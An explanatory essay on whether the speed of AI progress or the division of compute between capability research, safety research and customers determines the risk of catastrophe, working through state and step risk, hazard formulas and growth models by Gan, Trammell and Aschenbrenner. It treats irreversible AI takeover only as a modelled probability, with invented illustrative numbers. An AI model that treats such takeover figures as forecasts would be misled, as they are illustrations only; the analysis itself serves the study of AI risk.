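# Does the pace of AI progress matter, or only the split of compute between capabilities and safety?

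## What is the difference between the pace of AI progress and the split of compute?

The pace of AI progress is how much capability the leading AI companies gain per calendar month. The split is how those companies divide their compute (specialised chips, the data centres that hold them and the electricity that runs them) between making systems more capable, making them safer and serving customers. Researchers who study how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, mostly meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, disagree about which of the two determines the danger. In some models of the risk only the split matters, while in others a change in pace also changes the risk, even if the split stays the same.

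Suppose all work on AI, including safety work, ran at half its present speed. People would reach each new level of capability later, but they would know about as much about safety when they got there as they would have at full speed. They would also have twice as long with each generation of systems before the next one arrived. Whether this would make catastrophe more likely, less likely or neither depends on what is slowing down and where the danger comes from.

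### Three uses of compute

A frontier laboratory, a company at the leading edge of AI development, uses its compute in three ways. Capability research trains stronger models and runs experiments to find better methods. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) includes in safety research alignment, which tries to give models the aims their developers intended; interpretability, which studies models' inner workings; and testing models for dangerous behaviour. The remaining compute runs finished models for customers, answering questions, writing code and doing other paid work. All three uses draw on the same chips, so chip time spent on safety can't be used to train stronger models or earn money.

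Safety and capability research overlap in practice. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects most research to be a mixture of both in its policy proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, and thinks a regulator would find it very hard to tell the two apart. Laboratories' own figures are also rough. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute, based on best-effort labels for a single week of 2026. Gan's own scenario assumes a starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers.

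When total compute grows fast, the share spent on one use can fall even as the amount rises. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives an example. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.02 billion on serving paying customers, at most 44 percent of its $2.33 billion compute bill. A year later, it spent $2.38 billion on serving them, at most 27 percent of an $8.95 billion bill.

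A constant share of growing compute is a growing amount. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a laboratory that keeps its safety share at 5 percent has twice as much safety compute after six months, four times as much after a year and eight times as much after eighteen months. But a fixed amount of safety compute becomes a smaller share as the total grows. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured up to then to aligning superintelligent systems, over four years. At the growth rate in Gan's scenario, 20 percent of today's compute would be 1.25 percent of the total two years later. In Gan's baseline, learning depends on the share rather than the amount, so eight times the safety compute at a constant share yields no more knowledge per month than before, though other modellers could reasonably choose differently.

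Halving a laboratory's research share is a different proposal from halving its pace, because it slows the laboratory by less than half. Gan models what the AI Futures Project calls takeoff, the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and uses that group's figure of 18 months at full speed. He assumes that a laboratory must quadruple its research compute to double its research speed. Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent then leaves about 71 percent of the speed at a given date and capability. Since compute keeps growing, a slower laboratory also reaches the later stages with more chips. Takeoff therefore lengthens from 18 months to 22.1, whereas halving the speed would lengthen it to 36.

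### Hazard and probability

Modellers usually express the danger as a hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. With a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, H is 0.12 and the probability is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe happened in the earlier months.

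The correction matters for large dangers but hardly at all for small ones. The AI Futures Project works through an example in which takeoff at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Halving the hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5, and halving it again lowers the probability to 29 percent. A policy that removes a given fraction of the hazard can therefore lower the probability by many percentage points or only a few, depending on how large the hazard was to begin with.

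The AI Futures Project offered the 75 percent figure "for the sake of example", not as a measurement, and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan, whose unreviewed papers from November 2026 build on that example, treats 75 percent as the top of a range that starts at 25 percent.

### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid impact. If humanity has no means of deflecting asteroids, it is more likely to suffer an impact by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and the total risk does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Some economists,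 including Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call step risk "transition risk".

AI can pose both state risks and step risks. A deployed model that is inclined to act against its developers' intentions poses a state risk, because it gets new opportunities to do so every month it stays in use. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows poses a step risk, because the danger comes with the gain in capability, whether the laboratory takes one year or two to achieve it.

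Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain gain in capability carries a total step risk of 0.10, and that each month spent reaching it adds a state risk of 0.01. If the gain takes ten months, the cumulative hazard is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, a probability of about 18 percent. If it takes twenty months, the step risk is still 0.10 but the state risk doubles to 0.20, so the cumulative hazard is 0.30 and the probability is about 26 percent. Without the state risk, the two schedules would be equally dangerous.

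Safety research is missing from that sum. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts it in by writing the hazard at any moment as

hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state risk per month at the current level of capability, and k is the step risk per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k by the pace gives the step risk per month. S is safety knowledge, the accumulated results of safety research, which make every later system less dangerous. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard from both sources. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the starting share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at each later level to 36 percent of what it would have been. Gan has no data on that rate and chose it to fit the AI Futures Project's judgments.

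The twenty-month schedule above was more dangerous because safety research slowed along with everything else, so the extra time brought no extra knowledge. If safety research had kept its original speed, S would have been higher at every level of capability, and that might have outweighed the ten extra months of exposure. During a complete pause on capability research, the step term is zero. The state term continues at the capability level where research stopped, and it shrinks only as fast as knowledge grows.

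How much of the danger from AI is state risk and how much is step risk remains a matter of judgment. The EA Forum entry names AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, he thought the state risks of waiting in a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it. That comparison covers the time before advanced AI exists, so it doesn't settle how risky it is to linger once it does. Gan assumes that state and step risk each supply half of the hazard at full speed.

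### Four changes that are easy to confuse

People who argue for or against "slowing AI down" may mean quite different changes. The table starts from Gan's assumed split and uses illustrative shares to show how each change affects each use of compute.

| Change | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Pace of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% | full |
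| Everything slows | 50% | 5% | 45% | slower |
| Capability research slows, customers get the compute | 25% | 5% | 70% | slower |
| Capability research slows, safety gets the compute | 25% | 30% | 45% | slower |
| Safety grows at customers' expense | 50% | 15% | 35% | full |

When everything slows, capability and safety knowledge grow more slowly in the same proportion, and the shares stay the same. This is the half-speed world of the opening question. The opposite, a proportional speed-up of everything that affects risk, is a balanced acceleration. Slowing everything is the only change in the table that affects pace alone, but it is hard to do deliberately. A government could halve the chips a laboratory runs, but engineers would still think at their usual speed, and Gan assumes that half of a laboratory's safety learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute.

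If capability research slows and the freed compute goes to customers, safety research gets no more compute. It still gains ground, because capabilities advance less during each month of safety work. An extreme slowdown can remove that advantage. In the simplest of the AI Futures Project's options, a temporary pause, companies would use all their compute to serve customers. Taken literally, that would also stop safety research that needs a lot of compute.

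Sending the freed compute to safety changes both the pace and the split. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something close to this. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) describes his aim as slowing improvement enough for safety research and independent evaluation to catch up. If such a plan lowered the risk, we could not tell from the result alone how much of the reduction came from the slower pace and how much from the extra safety work. An argument for Amodei's plan therefore does not by itself establish that pace matters in its own right.

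The split between capabilities and safety shifts without changing the pace of progress only when safety's added compute comes out of the compute that serves customers. Capability research then keeps its half of the compute, and each milestone arrives on the same date as before. In one case Gan calculates, safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent while customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, so customers go without services they would otherwise have bought.

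### Why the question became practical, and three answers

Until 2026 this was largely a question for theorists. That year, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks that year while it tightened its safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to pace capability gains. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the plan within hours, according to PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*.

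The literature contains three answers to the half-speed question. The first is that only the split matters. If danger comes with gains in capability, and safety knowledge keeps pace with capability at any speed, then speed makes no difference. The second is that faster is safer, because every month of the dangerous period adds danger and faster progress shortens that period. The third is that slower is safer, because some of what people need to learn takes calendar time, however many chips they have, and a month spent learning it can remove more danger than the month adds.

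## When would only the split matter?

The view that only the split matters predates the current debate about AI, and its simplest versions leave out safety research entirely.

### Urns, revolvers and proportions

Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls do no great harm, but a black one destroys the civilisation that draws it. Suppose each ball has a 5 percent chance of being black and humanity will draw ten. The chance of drawing at least one black ball is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, whether the draws take ten years or a hundred. Drawing faster only makes any black ball turn up sooner.

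In 2016, the economist Charles Jones included much the same idea in a model of economic growth, under the name "Russian roulette". As Trammell and Aschenbrenner restate it, each proportional gain in technology carries the same hazard, however quickly it comes. If one doubling of technology carries a cumulative hazard of 0.07, two doublings carry 0.14, whether they take twenty years or eighty. Society can still choose how far to advance technology. Jones finds that if people get little from extra consumption once they are rich, the best policy is to stop at some finite level of technology. How fast society approaches that level has no effect on the risk.

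Nobody in these stories can change the colour of the balls or take a bullet out of the revolver. Safety research is meant to reduce the danger in this way. In 2002, Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" for favouring such research over riskier work. His 2014 definition, quoted in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), is that we should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce existential risk. The order of arrival is what counts. For example, a vaccine is worth more if it comes before the pathogen than after it, even if both arrive ten years later than expected.

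Differential technological development need not slow science as a whole. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes it as directing effort towards goals other than faster progress. It also cites earlier growth models by Jones (2016) and Aschenbrenner (2020) in which inventors choose between conventional and safety technology. Gan describes moving compute between capability and safety research as a quantitative form of differential technological development, which makes the split a matter of the direction of progress rather than its speed.

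The clearest early statement that speed alone makes no difference is a comment on the forum LessWrong. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked readers whether slower growth would help friendly AI, meaning AI with aims that are good for humanity, arrive before unfriendly AI. He leaned towards yes, because he thought friendly AI needed more research that people must do in sequence. A commenter, mwengler, replied that if a slower economy leaves the proportions of work unchanged, it doesn't improve the odds and "merely delays" whichever outcome is coming. mwengler added that the odds would improve if everyone except Yudkowsky slowed down, because that would change the proportions.

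### How time drops out

The proportions argument can be written as two equations. Let F be capability, running from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end, and let K be total compute. A share x of the compute goes to capability research and a share s to safety research. Capability then grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

Gan uses this equation, in which the factor φ(F) is the productivity of research at capability F. This productivity can rise as AI systems take over more of the work. The exponent ε measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. At ε = 1/2, quadrupling compute doubles research speed.

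Now give safety knowledge S an equation of the same form, which Gan does not do:

dS/dt = σ(F) × (sK)^η.

Here σ(F) is the productivity of safety research at capability F, and η measures how strongly safety research responds to compute. The risk depends on how much safety knowledge exists when each new capability arrives. To find that out, divide the second equation by the first:

dS/dF = [σ(F)/φ(F)] × (s^η / x^ε) × K^(η − ε).

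Time has disappeared, because both rates were rates per month and the months cancel. Total compute is still there, but if η = ε its exponent is zero and it disappears as well:

dS/dF = [σ(F)/φ(F)] × (s/x)^ε.

The safety knowledge gained per unit of capability progress depends only on the ratio of safety compute to capability compute and on two productivities, which themselves depend only on capability. A laboratory with ten times the chips and the same split therefore gains exactly as much safety knowledge between one capability level and the next, but reaches the next level sooner.

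The two productivities need not be equal or rise together. If AI systems are far better at capability research than at safety research, σ/φ falls as capability grows, and the later stages become more dangerous whether the schedule is fast or slow.

The hazard works in the same way. Without state risk, the formula for the monthly hazard shrinks to k(F) × dF/dt × e^(−S). Over a short time dt this adds k(F) × e^(−S) × dF to the cumulative hazard, so the total is

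H = ∫ k(F) × e^(−S(F)) dF, taken from F = 0 to F = 1.

The total risk is a sum over levels of capability, and it doesn't include dates or speed. Slower progress lowers the monthly hazard but makes it last proportionally longer, so the total stays the same.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Let capability rise evenly from 0 to 1, let the unprotected step risk be 2 per unit of capability, and let safety knowledge be S = rF, so that r is the knowledge gained per unit of capability. These values are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not estimate anything. The integral comes to

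H = 2 × (1 − e^(−r)) / r.

Without any safety research (r = 0), H is 2 and the probability of catastrophe is 86 percent. With r = 1, H is 1.26 and the probability is 72 percent.

Suppose the rise takes 18 months. Halfway through, at month 9, the hazard is about 0.067 a month. If the rise takes 36 months instead, the hazard at the halfway point, month 18, is about 0.034 a month. The hazard is half as high but lasts twice as long, so the probability over the whole rise is 72 percent on both schedules. A split that raises r to 2 lowers H to 0.86 and the probability to 58 percent on either schedule.

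If ε and η are both 1/2, doubling r requires quadrupling the ratio of safety to capability compute. The table starts from Gan's assumed split, with r set to 1 at that split.

| Change | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Pace | r | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% | full | 1 | 72% |
| Everything runs at half speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | half | 1 | 72% |
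| Safety takes compute from customers | 50% | 20% | 30% | full | 2 | 58% |
| Safety takes compute from capability research | 39.3% | 15.7% | 45% | 89% of full | 2 | 58% |
| Capability research shrinks and customers get the compute | 12.5% | 5% | 82.5% | half | 2 | 58% |

In two of the rows, capability research runs at half speed, but the risks differ by 14 percentage points because safety research also slowed in only one of them. So even in a model where pace has no effect of its own, slowing capability research can lower the risk by changing its ratio to safety research. A laboratory could get the same reduction at full speed by moving compute from serving customers to safety research.

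### What the result depends on

The result needs five conditions:

1. The split at each level of capability is the same on a slow schedule as on a fast one.
2. Safety research responds to extra compute as strongly as capability research does.
3. Safety research has no input that is tied to the calendar.
4. No danger accrues merely because time passes.
5. Every schedule reaches the same capabilities in the end.

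Only the split matters even if it changes as capability grows, but if it changes with the date, pace matters too. Wei Dai, another commenter in the 2013 thread, gave an example with made-up quantities. Unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, while the world does 10 units a year on the first and 1 unit on the second. Without economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 percent a year, it arrives after about 35. Either way, the friendly project has done only about 100 of its 2,000 units by then, which is mwengler's point. But Dai was counting on something to change the proportions before unfriendly AI arrived, and 100 years leaves more time for that than 35. He allowed that growth might make such a change more likely in any given year, though not by enough to make up for the lost years.

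Yudkowsky added that the movement most likely to bring about the change was growing faster than the economy. Another commenter, owencb, thought this was the strongest argument that growth might be bad, but noted that it depends on how closely the movement's growth follows the economy's. Slowing AI gains nothing if concern about AI grows in step with AI, because the concern slows too, but if concern grows over time regardless of AI progress, slowing AI gives safety a larger share by the time each new capability arrives.

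Equal exponents are a strict requirement, because a slowdown changes the risk whenever they differ, even if the split stays fixed. In the illustration with constant compute and r = 1, removing three quarters of the chips without changing the shares halves the speed of capability research if ε = 1/2. If η is also 1/2, safety research slows equally and the risk stays at 72 percent. If η is 1/4, safety research keeps 71 percent of its speed, r rises to 1.41 and the risk falls to 66 percent. If η is 3/4, safety research slows more than capability research and the risk rises to 76 percent.

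Unless η and ε are equal, it also matters whether progress slows because there are fewer chips or because people work more slowly. Suppose η is smaller than ε, and all research slows because people work more slowly while the stock of chips keeps growing. The laboratory then has more compute at each level of capability than it would have had on the fast schedule. Extra compute favours capability research here, so the slower schedule is more dangerous.

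Gan's own baseline, in which safety learning depends on the share of compute and not the amount, does not meet this condition. Under that rule, removing three quarters of the chips would halve the pace of capability and leave the pace of safety learning unchanged. In the illustration, r would double and the risk would drop to 58 percent with no change in the split. An early version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper contains a condition closely related to equal exponents. Spending a constant fraction of output on safety holds risk constant only if the size of the economy has exactly zero effect on risk, which the paper calls a "knife-edge" assumption. Assuming η = ε is also a knife-edge assumption, because nothing about research obviously makes the two exponents equal.

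Some safety research may take a fixed amount of calendar time, such as an experiment that has to run for a year or a line of thought that nobody can hurry. If this adds a constant amount c to safety knowledge each month, the knowledge gained per unit of capability includes an extra term, c divided by the pace of progress, so slowing down increases protection. Yudkowsky's argument about research done in sequence is of this kind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an extreme case where safeguards improve on a fixed timetable whatever happens to technology. Speeding up technology alone can then turn a finite cumulative hazard into an infinite one, so that a catastrophe people might have escaped becomes certain. They conclude that results about the overall speed of progress apply only when every determinant of the hazard speeds up together.

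Pace also matters when there is state risk, because a slower schedule adds risk by extending the months of exposure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner base their case for faster progress on the observation that standing still is not safe once any risky technology exists.

The danger that builds up over time can also come from sources other than AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, considered this case in an early post on differential technological development, using a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophic risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 percent, of which AI accounted for 5 percentage points. Open Philanthropy spread the other 14 points evenly from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe advanced AI would eliminate those risks. On those assumptions, getting advanced AI five years sooner removes about 0.8 points of other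 risk. Hurrying would cancel that gain if it raised the risk from AI by about a sixth, from 5 percent to 5.8. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the survey's figures and did not try to estimate how much hurrying would raise the AI risk. The exercise still shows that pace can matter because of dangers that a model of AI alone leaves out.

The months cancel only if step risk is also proportional to the pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the monthly hazard depend on the pace raised to a power, ζ, and the urn and Russian roulette are the case where ζ is 1. If ζ is above 1, inventions are more dangerous when they arrive together, as they might be if one small group of evaluators had to examine several new models at once. In the illustration with r = 1, stretching the schedule from 18 to 36 months would lower the risk from 72 to 59 percent if ζ were 1.5, but raise it to 83 percent if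 ζ were 0.5.

Finally, for only the split to matter, a slowdown must not turn into a stop. If development in the illustration ended for good at F = 0.5, the risk would be 54 percent instead of 72, because nobody would take the later steps. With step risk alone, stopping is always the safest course, which is consistent with the claim that pace doesn't matter among schedules that complete every step. Counting risk only up to a fixed date can also mislead. By month 18 the fast schedule has run its whole 72 percent risk and the slow one only 54 percent, but the slow one still has half of its capability gains ahead. A slowdown can therefore lower the forecast risk of catastrophe "by 2030" without lowering the eventual risk.

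### When AI systems do both kinds of research

Of the five conditions, the second and third look least plausible while people do the research. Doubling the size of a data centre does not make engineers think faster, and safety research may rely more heavily on people than capability research does. The strongest argument for the first answer is that this difference will fade once AI systems can do most of the work, because a laboratory can then assign copies of the same model to either task. One copy might design an interpretability experiment and another a better training method, but both run on the same chips at the same speed. Doubling compute then doubles the number of researchers of both kinds, a better model improves both, and very little of the work still depends on calendar time rather than compute.

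Full defences of this argument are hard to find in print, though parts of it have supporters. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. According to Gan, Amodei argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, σ rises with capability, as φ does, and some of the benefit of better AI goes to safety automatically.

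Gan agrees only in part. In his scenario, capability research at the end of takeoff is ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute, because the models doing it have improved. A month of safety research at a given share of compute yields the same amount of knowledge throughout, except in a variant where the yield triples. Together, these assumptions mean that AI helps capability research more than safety research, which would make the late stages of takeoff more dangerous without making the pace matter in itself. The pace matters in Gan's model because safety learning does not depend on the total amount of compute, and because half of the hazard at full speed is state risk.

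The same-chips argument supports the third condition better than the second. If software does the thinking, fewer steps have to wait for people, although some may still have to wait for events in the outside world. But the two kinds of research can use the same chips without their returns diminishing at the same rate, as η = ε requires. Capability research has quick, easy measures of success, so ten thousand extra copies of a model can try ten thousand variations and keep whatever scores best. Where safety research lacks such a measure, the extra copies may add much less. In that case η would be below ε, and adding chips at the same split would mean less safety knowledge at each level of capability.

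Gan notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, so its response to compute is also unknown, and his value of 1/2 for ε is illustrative. Even equal exponents would not make the split all that matters, because the same-chips argument concerns how knowledge accumulates. If two laboratories had identical chips and splits but one ran at half the speed, they would still keep each generation of systems in use for different lengths of time.

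## Can faster progress lower risk by shortening the dangerous period?

If a technology is dangerous every month it stays in use, replacing it sooner with something safer reduces the total danger. The argument that faster progress is safer is based on this idea. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner, gives the fullest version of the argument. It considers technology as a whole over decades and centuries, with AI as one example alongside nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

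In 2020, Aschenbrenner, then the paper's only author, modelled an economy that could direct its research towards consumption or safety, and in which the danger grew with consumption. By December 2024, he and Trammell had made the danger depend on technology itself and added an analysis of step risk. In the December 2025 version, they examine which rate of technological growth minimises the risk and conclude that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". The equations below come from the 2024 version.

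### Adding up risk by technology level

The simplest model leaves out economics and policy. Let A be the level of technology, which keeps rising without limit, and let δ(A) be the hazard at that level. The hazard is always above zero, but it can rise or fall as technology advances, since some inventions make pathogens easier to engineer and others make vaccines easier to develop. The cumulative hazard is the sum over all future dates:

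H = ∫ δ(A) dt.

Technology passes through each level exactly once, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner can add up the same hazard over levels of technology:

H = ∫ δ(A) × (1 / pace at A) dA.

The pace is the amount of technology gained per year, so one divided by the pace is the time society spends on each unit of progress. Speeding up reduces that time without changing the hazard rate δ(A). Suppose society takes a century to pass through a range of technology levels where the hazard averages 1 percent a year. The cumulative hazard is 1, and the chance of surviving is 37 percent. At twice the pace, this takes fifty years, the cumulative hazard is 0.5, and the chance of surviving is 61 percent.

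Getting through the dangerous period faster lowers the total risk, because each dangerous level lasts for less time. People living through it might still think the faster path was more dangerous. If the hazard rises at first, acceleration makes it rise more quickly from year to year.

A temporary acceleration improves the odds of long-run survival only if the total hazard over all future time is finite. If the hazard never falls below 0.1 percent a year, catastrophe is eventually certain with or without the acceleration. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make an infinite total finite. Suppose the hazard is 1/A per century, where A is the level of technology and equals 1 + t after t centuries. The hazard then falls so slowly that its total is infinite. If A grows as (1 + t)² instead, the total is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent.

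Permanent stagnation has the opposite effect because it keeps the hazard at its current level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924 conditions. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to repeat the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs, and if this happened enough times, one of them would presumably end in disaster.

The result applies when society moves faster through a range of technology levels and then continues at the usual pace. If society instead waits after the burst of progress until the old schedule catches up, it spends less time at the earlier levels and more at a later one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this could raise or lower risk. An example would be a laboratory that rushed to a dangerous capability and then paused there.

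### The same argument in the illustration

The illustrative model in the previous section had a step risk of 2 before any protection, and safety knowledge that grew in proportion to capability (r = 1). Pace made no difference to the result. Now add a state risk of 0.05 a month, also before protection, at every level of capability. If the rise in capability takes T months, the cumulative hazard is

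H = (2 + 0.05 × T) × (1 − e^(−1)).

| Length of the rise | Probability of catastrophe with step risk only | With state risk added |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 72% | 79% |
| 18 months | 72% | 84% |
| 36 months | 72% | 91% |

With these invented numbers, faster progress can remove only part of the risk. Even an instantaneous rise would leave the 72 percent that comes from step risk.

The table also assumes that the danger ends when capability reaches its final level. If the state risk instead continues with no further gains in safety knowledge, the 18-month schedule adds another 18 months of exposure by month 36. Its probability of catastrophe is then 89 percent, compared with 91 percent on the slow schedule, and both keep rising towards 100 percent. Shortening the dangerous period helps most when a safe period follows, and nothing in the simple model implies that one will.

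### Why a richer society might become safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress could shorten the dangerous period because people will pay more for safety as they get richer. In *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner observes that we sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than people did a hundred years ago, because we are richer. A poor society spends nearly everything on consumption, so danger grows with the economy. Once people are rich enough, they shift resources to safety and the danger falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have used the same idea to explain why pollution may worsen and then improve as countries develop.

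In the policy version of the model, technology sets the most that people could consume, and a planner chooses what fraction q of it they actually do consume. The rest pays for safety, either directly, as with systems that detect pandemics, or through bans on profitable but risky activities. The hazard is

hazard = D × A^α × q^β,

where D is a constant. The exponent α says how strongly technology raises the danger if policy stays the same, and β how strongly sacrifices reduce it. Both are positive, β is above 1, and the model needs β to be larger than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, doubling technology doubles the hazard if people consume everything they can. If they keep consumption at its old level and spend the whole gain on safety, q halves, and the hazard falls to half of what it was.

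Whether the planner will spend enough depends on a third number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being if γ is 1, but less than the previous doubling if γ is above 1, so that well-being approaches a ceiling. When γ is above 1, a rich society loses little well-being by giving up another 1 percent of its consumption, while the future it could lose is still valuable, so it tolerates less danger as it grows richer.

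For humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely in this model, γ must be greater than 1. If it is exactly 1, the hazard falls roughly as one divided by time, which is too slow for the total to be finite. Below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic estimates that put γ above 1 and use 1.5 in their simulation. Technology grows by 2 percent a year and, once safety spending is under way, the hazard eventually falls by about 0.4 percent a year:

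rate of decline = growth rate × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1).

Consumption still grows, but at 0.8 percent a year, since safety takes an increasing share of what people could have had.

The simulation begins in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard reaches 0.1 percent a year today, peaks about 25 years from now and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent. If all technology jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of a hazard slightly above 0.1 percent a year. The authors chose some of the parameters to match a commonly cited guess about today's hazard and others to make the graph clear, so neither the survival chance nor the gain from the jump is a forecast.

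A longer acceleration also helps in this model because people who expect faster growth value the future more, and so have reason to protect it more carefully now. Very slow growth can make survival impossible even if technology never stops improving. With the simulation's values, if technology grew only as a power of time, it would have to grow faster than time to the fifth power for the cumulative hazard to stay finite.

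One can accept the wealth effect and still give priority to safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes the same "pivot to safety" in standard economic models and presents it as a reason to take seriously the view that safety should come before faster growth, other things being equal. It also gives the case for acceleration, which is that becoming rich sooner may shorten the dangerous period even if it makes each year more dangerous.

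### Is the danger temporary?

The argument depends on humanity being in a "time of perils", a term used by the astronomer Carl Sagan and others for a period in which humanity can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to believe we are in one. According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers the best argument for a time of perils to be that risk rises and then falls as societies grow richer. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model treated consumption as the source of danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. A society can become richer and more cautious about consumption without doing much about engineered pathogens or AI.

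Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft and that the current model withstands the objection. In that model the hazard rises with technology as long as people keep consuming the same fraction of what they could consume. They agree with Thorstad that earlier writers mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without defending it.

Their change answers part of the objection, but much of his doubt also applies to their assumption that β is larger than α. Under this assumption, a society can always reduce the hazard by putting the gains from new technology into safety. If β is not larger than α, the hazard can't fall unless consumption eventually falls to nothing. In that case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard disaster as unavoidable and the speed of growth as irrelevant to its probability. The experience of AI so far is too short to show whether spending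 on safety can reduce the danger from advanced systems faster than progress increases it.

In the 2020 version, Aschenbrenner already wrote that avoiding an eventual catastrophe might be impossible if danger grew quickly with the size of the economy and research yielded rapidly diminishing returns. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of that version written with input from Trammell, found several common objections weak but some less common ones strong. It concluded that Aschenbrenner's paper should not change readers' views much.

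Even if catastrophe is certain, its timing can vary. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, from the same series, points out that a civilisation that won't last a billion years might still last 10,000, and asks whether growth or safety spending would then do more good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if γ is below 1, acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy. It quickly brings society to a permanent level of danger that may be higher than the earlier level.

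A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raised the related objection that stagnation might be better than growth if risk is low today and the coming peak is very high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's hazard is 0.01 percent a year and that getting past the peak means a century at 1 percent a year. That century carries a cumulative hazard of 1, which would take 10,000 years to build up at today's rate. Someone who cares about the next thousand years would therefore choose stagnation, while someone who cares about the next million would choose growth, provided the world is safe after the peak. The theorem that stagnation is fatal is about an infinite future, so it has little bearing on whether to delay AI by a year or two.

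### When rapid steps are more dangerous

The argument so far has concerned state risk. For step risk, the effect of pace depends on ζ, the exponent on pace from the previous section. Without any policy response, faster progress lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, has no effect if ζ equals 1, and raises total risk if ζ is above 1. When ζ is above 1, the hazard is convex in the rate of experimentation, so doubling the rate more than doubles the hazard.

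A policy response can change these results. When new technology arrives faster, the planner has more danger to deal with at each moment and makes larger sacrifices. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

This threshold is always above 1, so faster progress can be safer even when simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than successive ones. This is partly because, in the model, one sacrifice can cover several experiments. Society may have to halve its consumption for two periods if it runs two risky experiments one after the other, but for only one period if it runs them together.

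The authors admit that the model exaggerates this saving. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens helps protect against releases from every biology laboratory, but each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. Some AI safety work, such as a better method for detecting deception, would also apply to many models, but each new model would still need its own testing before release.

State risk and convex step risk pull in opposite directions, so the safest pace lies somewhere between standing still and going as fast as possible. A simplified case without safety research shows how this works. Let ζ be 2, so that the step risk from a certain gain in capability is 20/T when the gain takes T months, and let state risk be 0.05 a month:

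H = 0.05 × T + 20/T.

At 20 months, each source of risk contributes 1 to H, giving its lowest possible value of 2. H rises to 2.5 at 10 months, because the steps come too quickly, and at 40 months, because the exposure lasts too long. If the state risk were a quarter as large, the safest duration would be 40 months. With no state risk, slower would always be safer.

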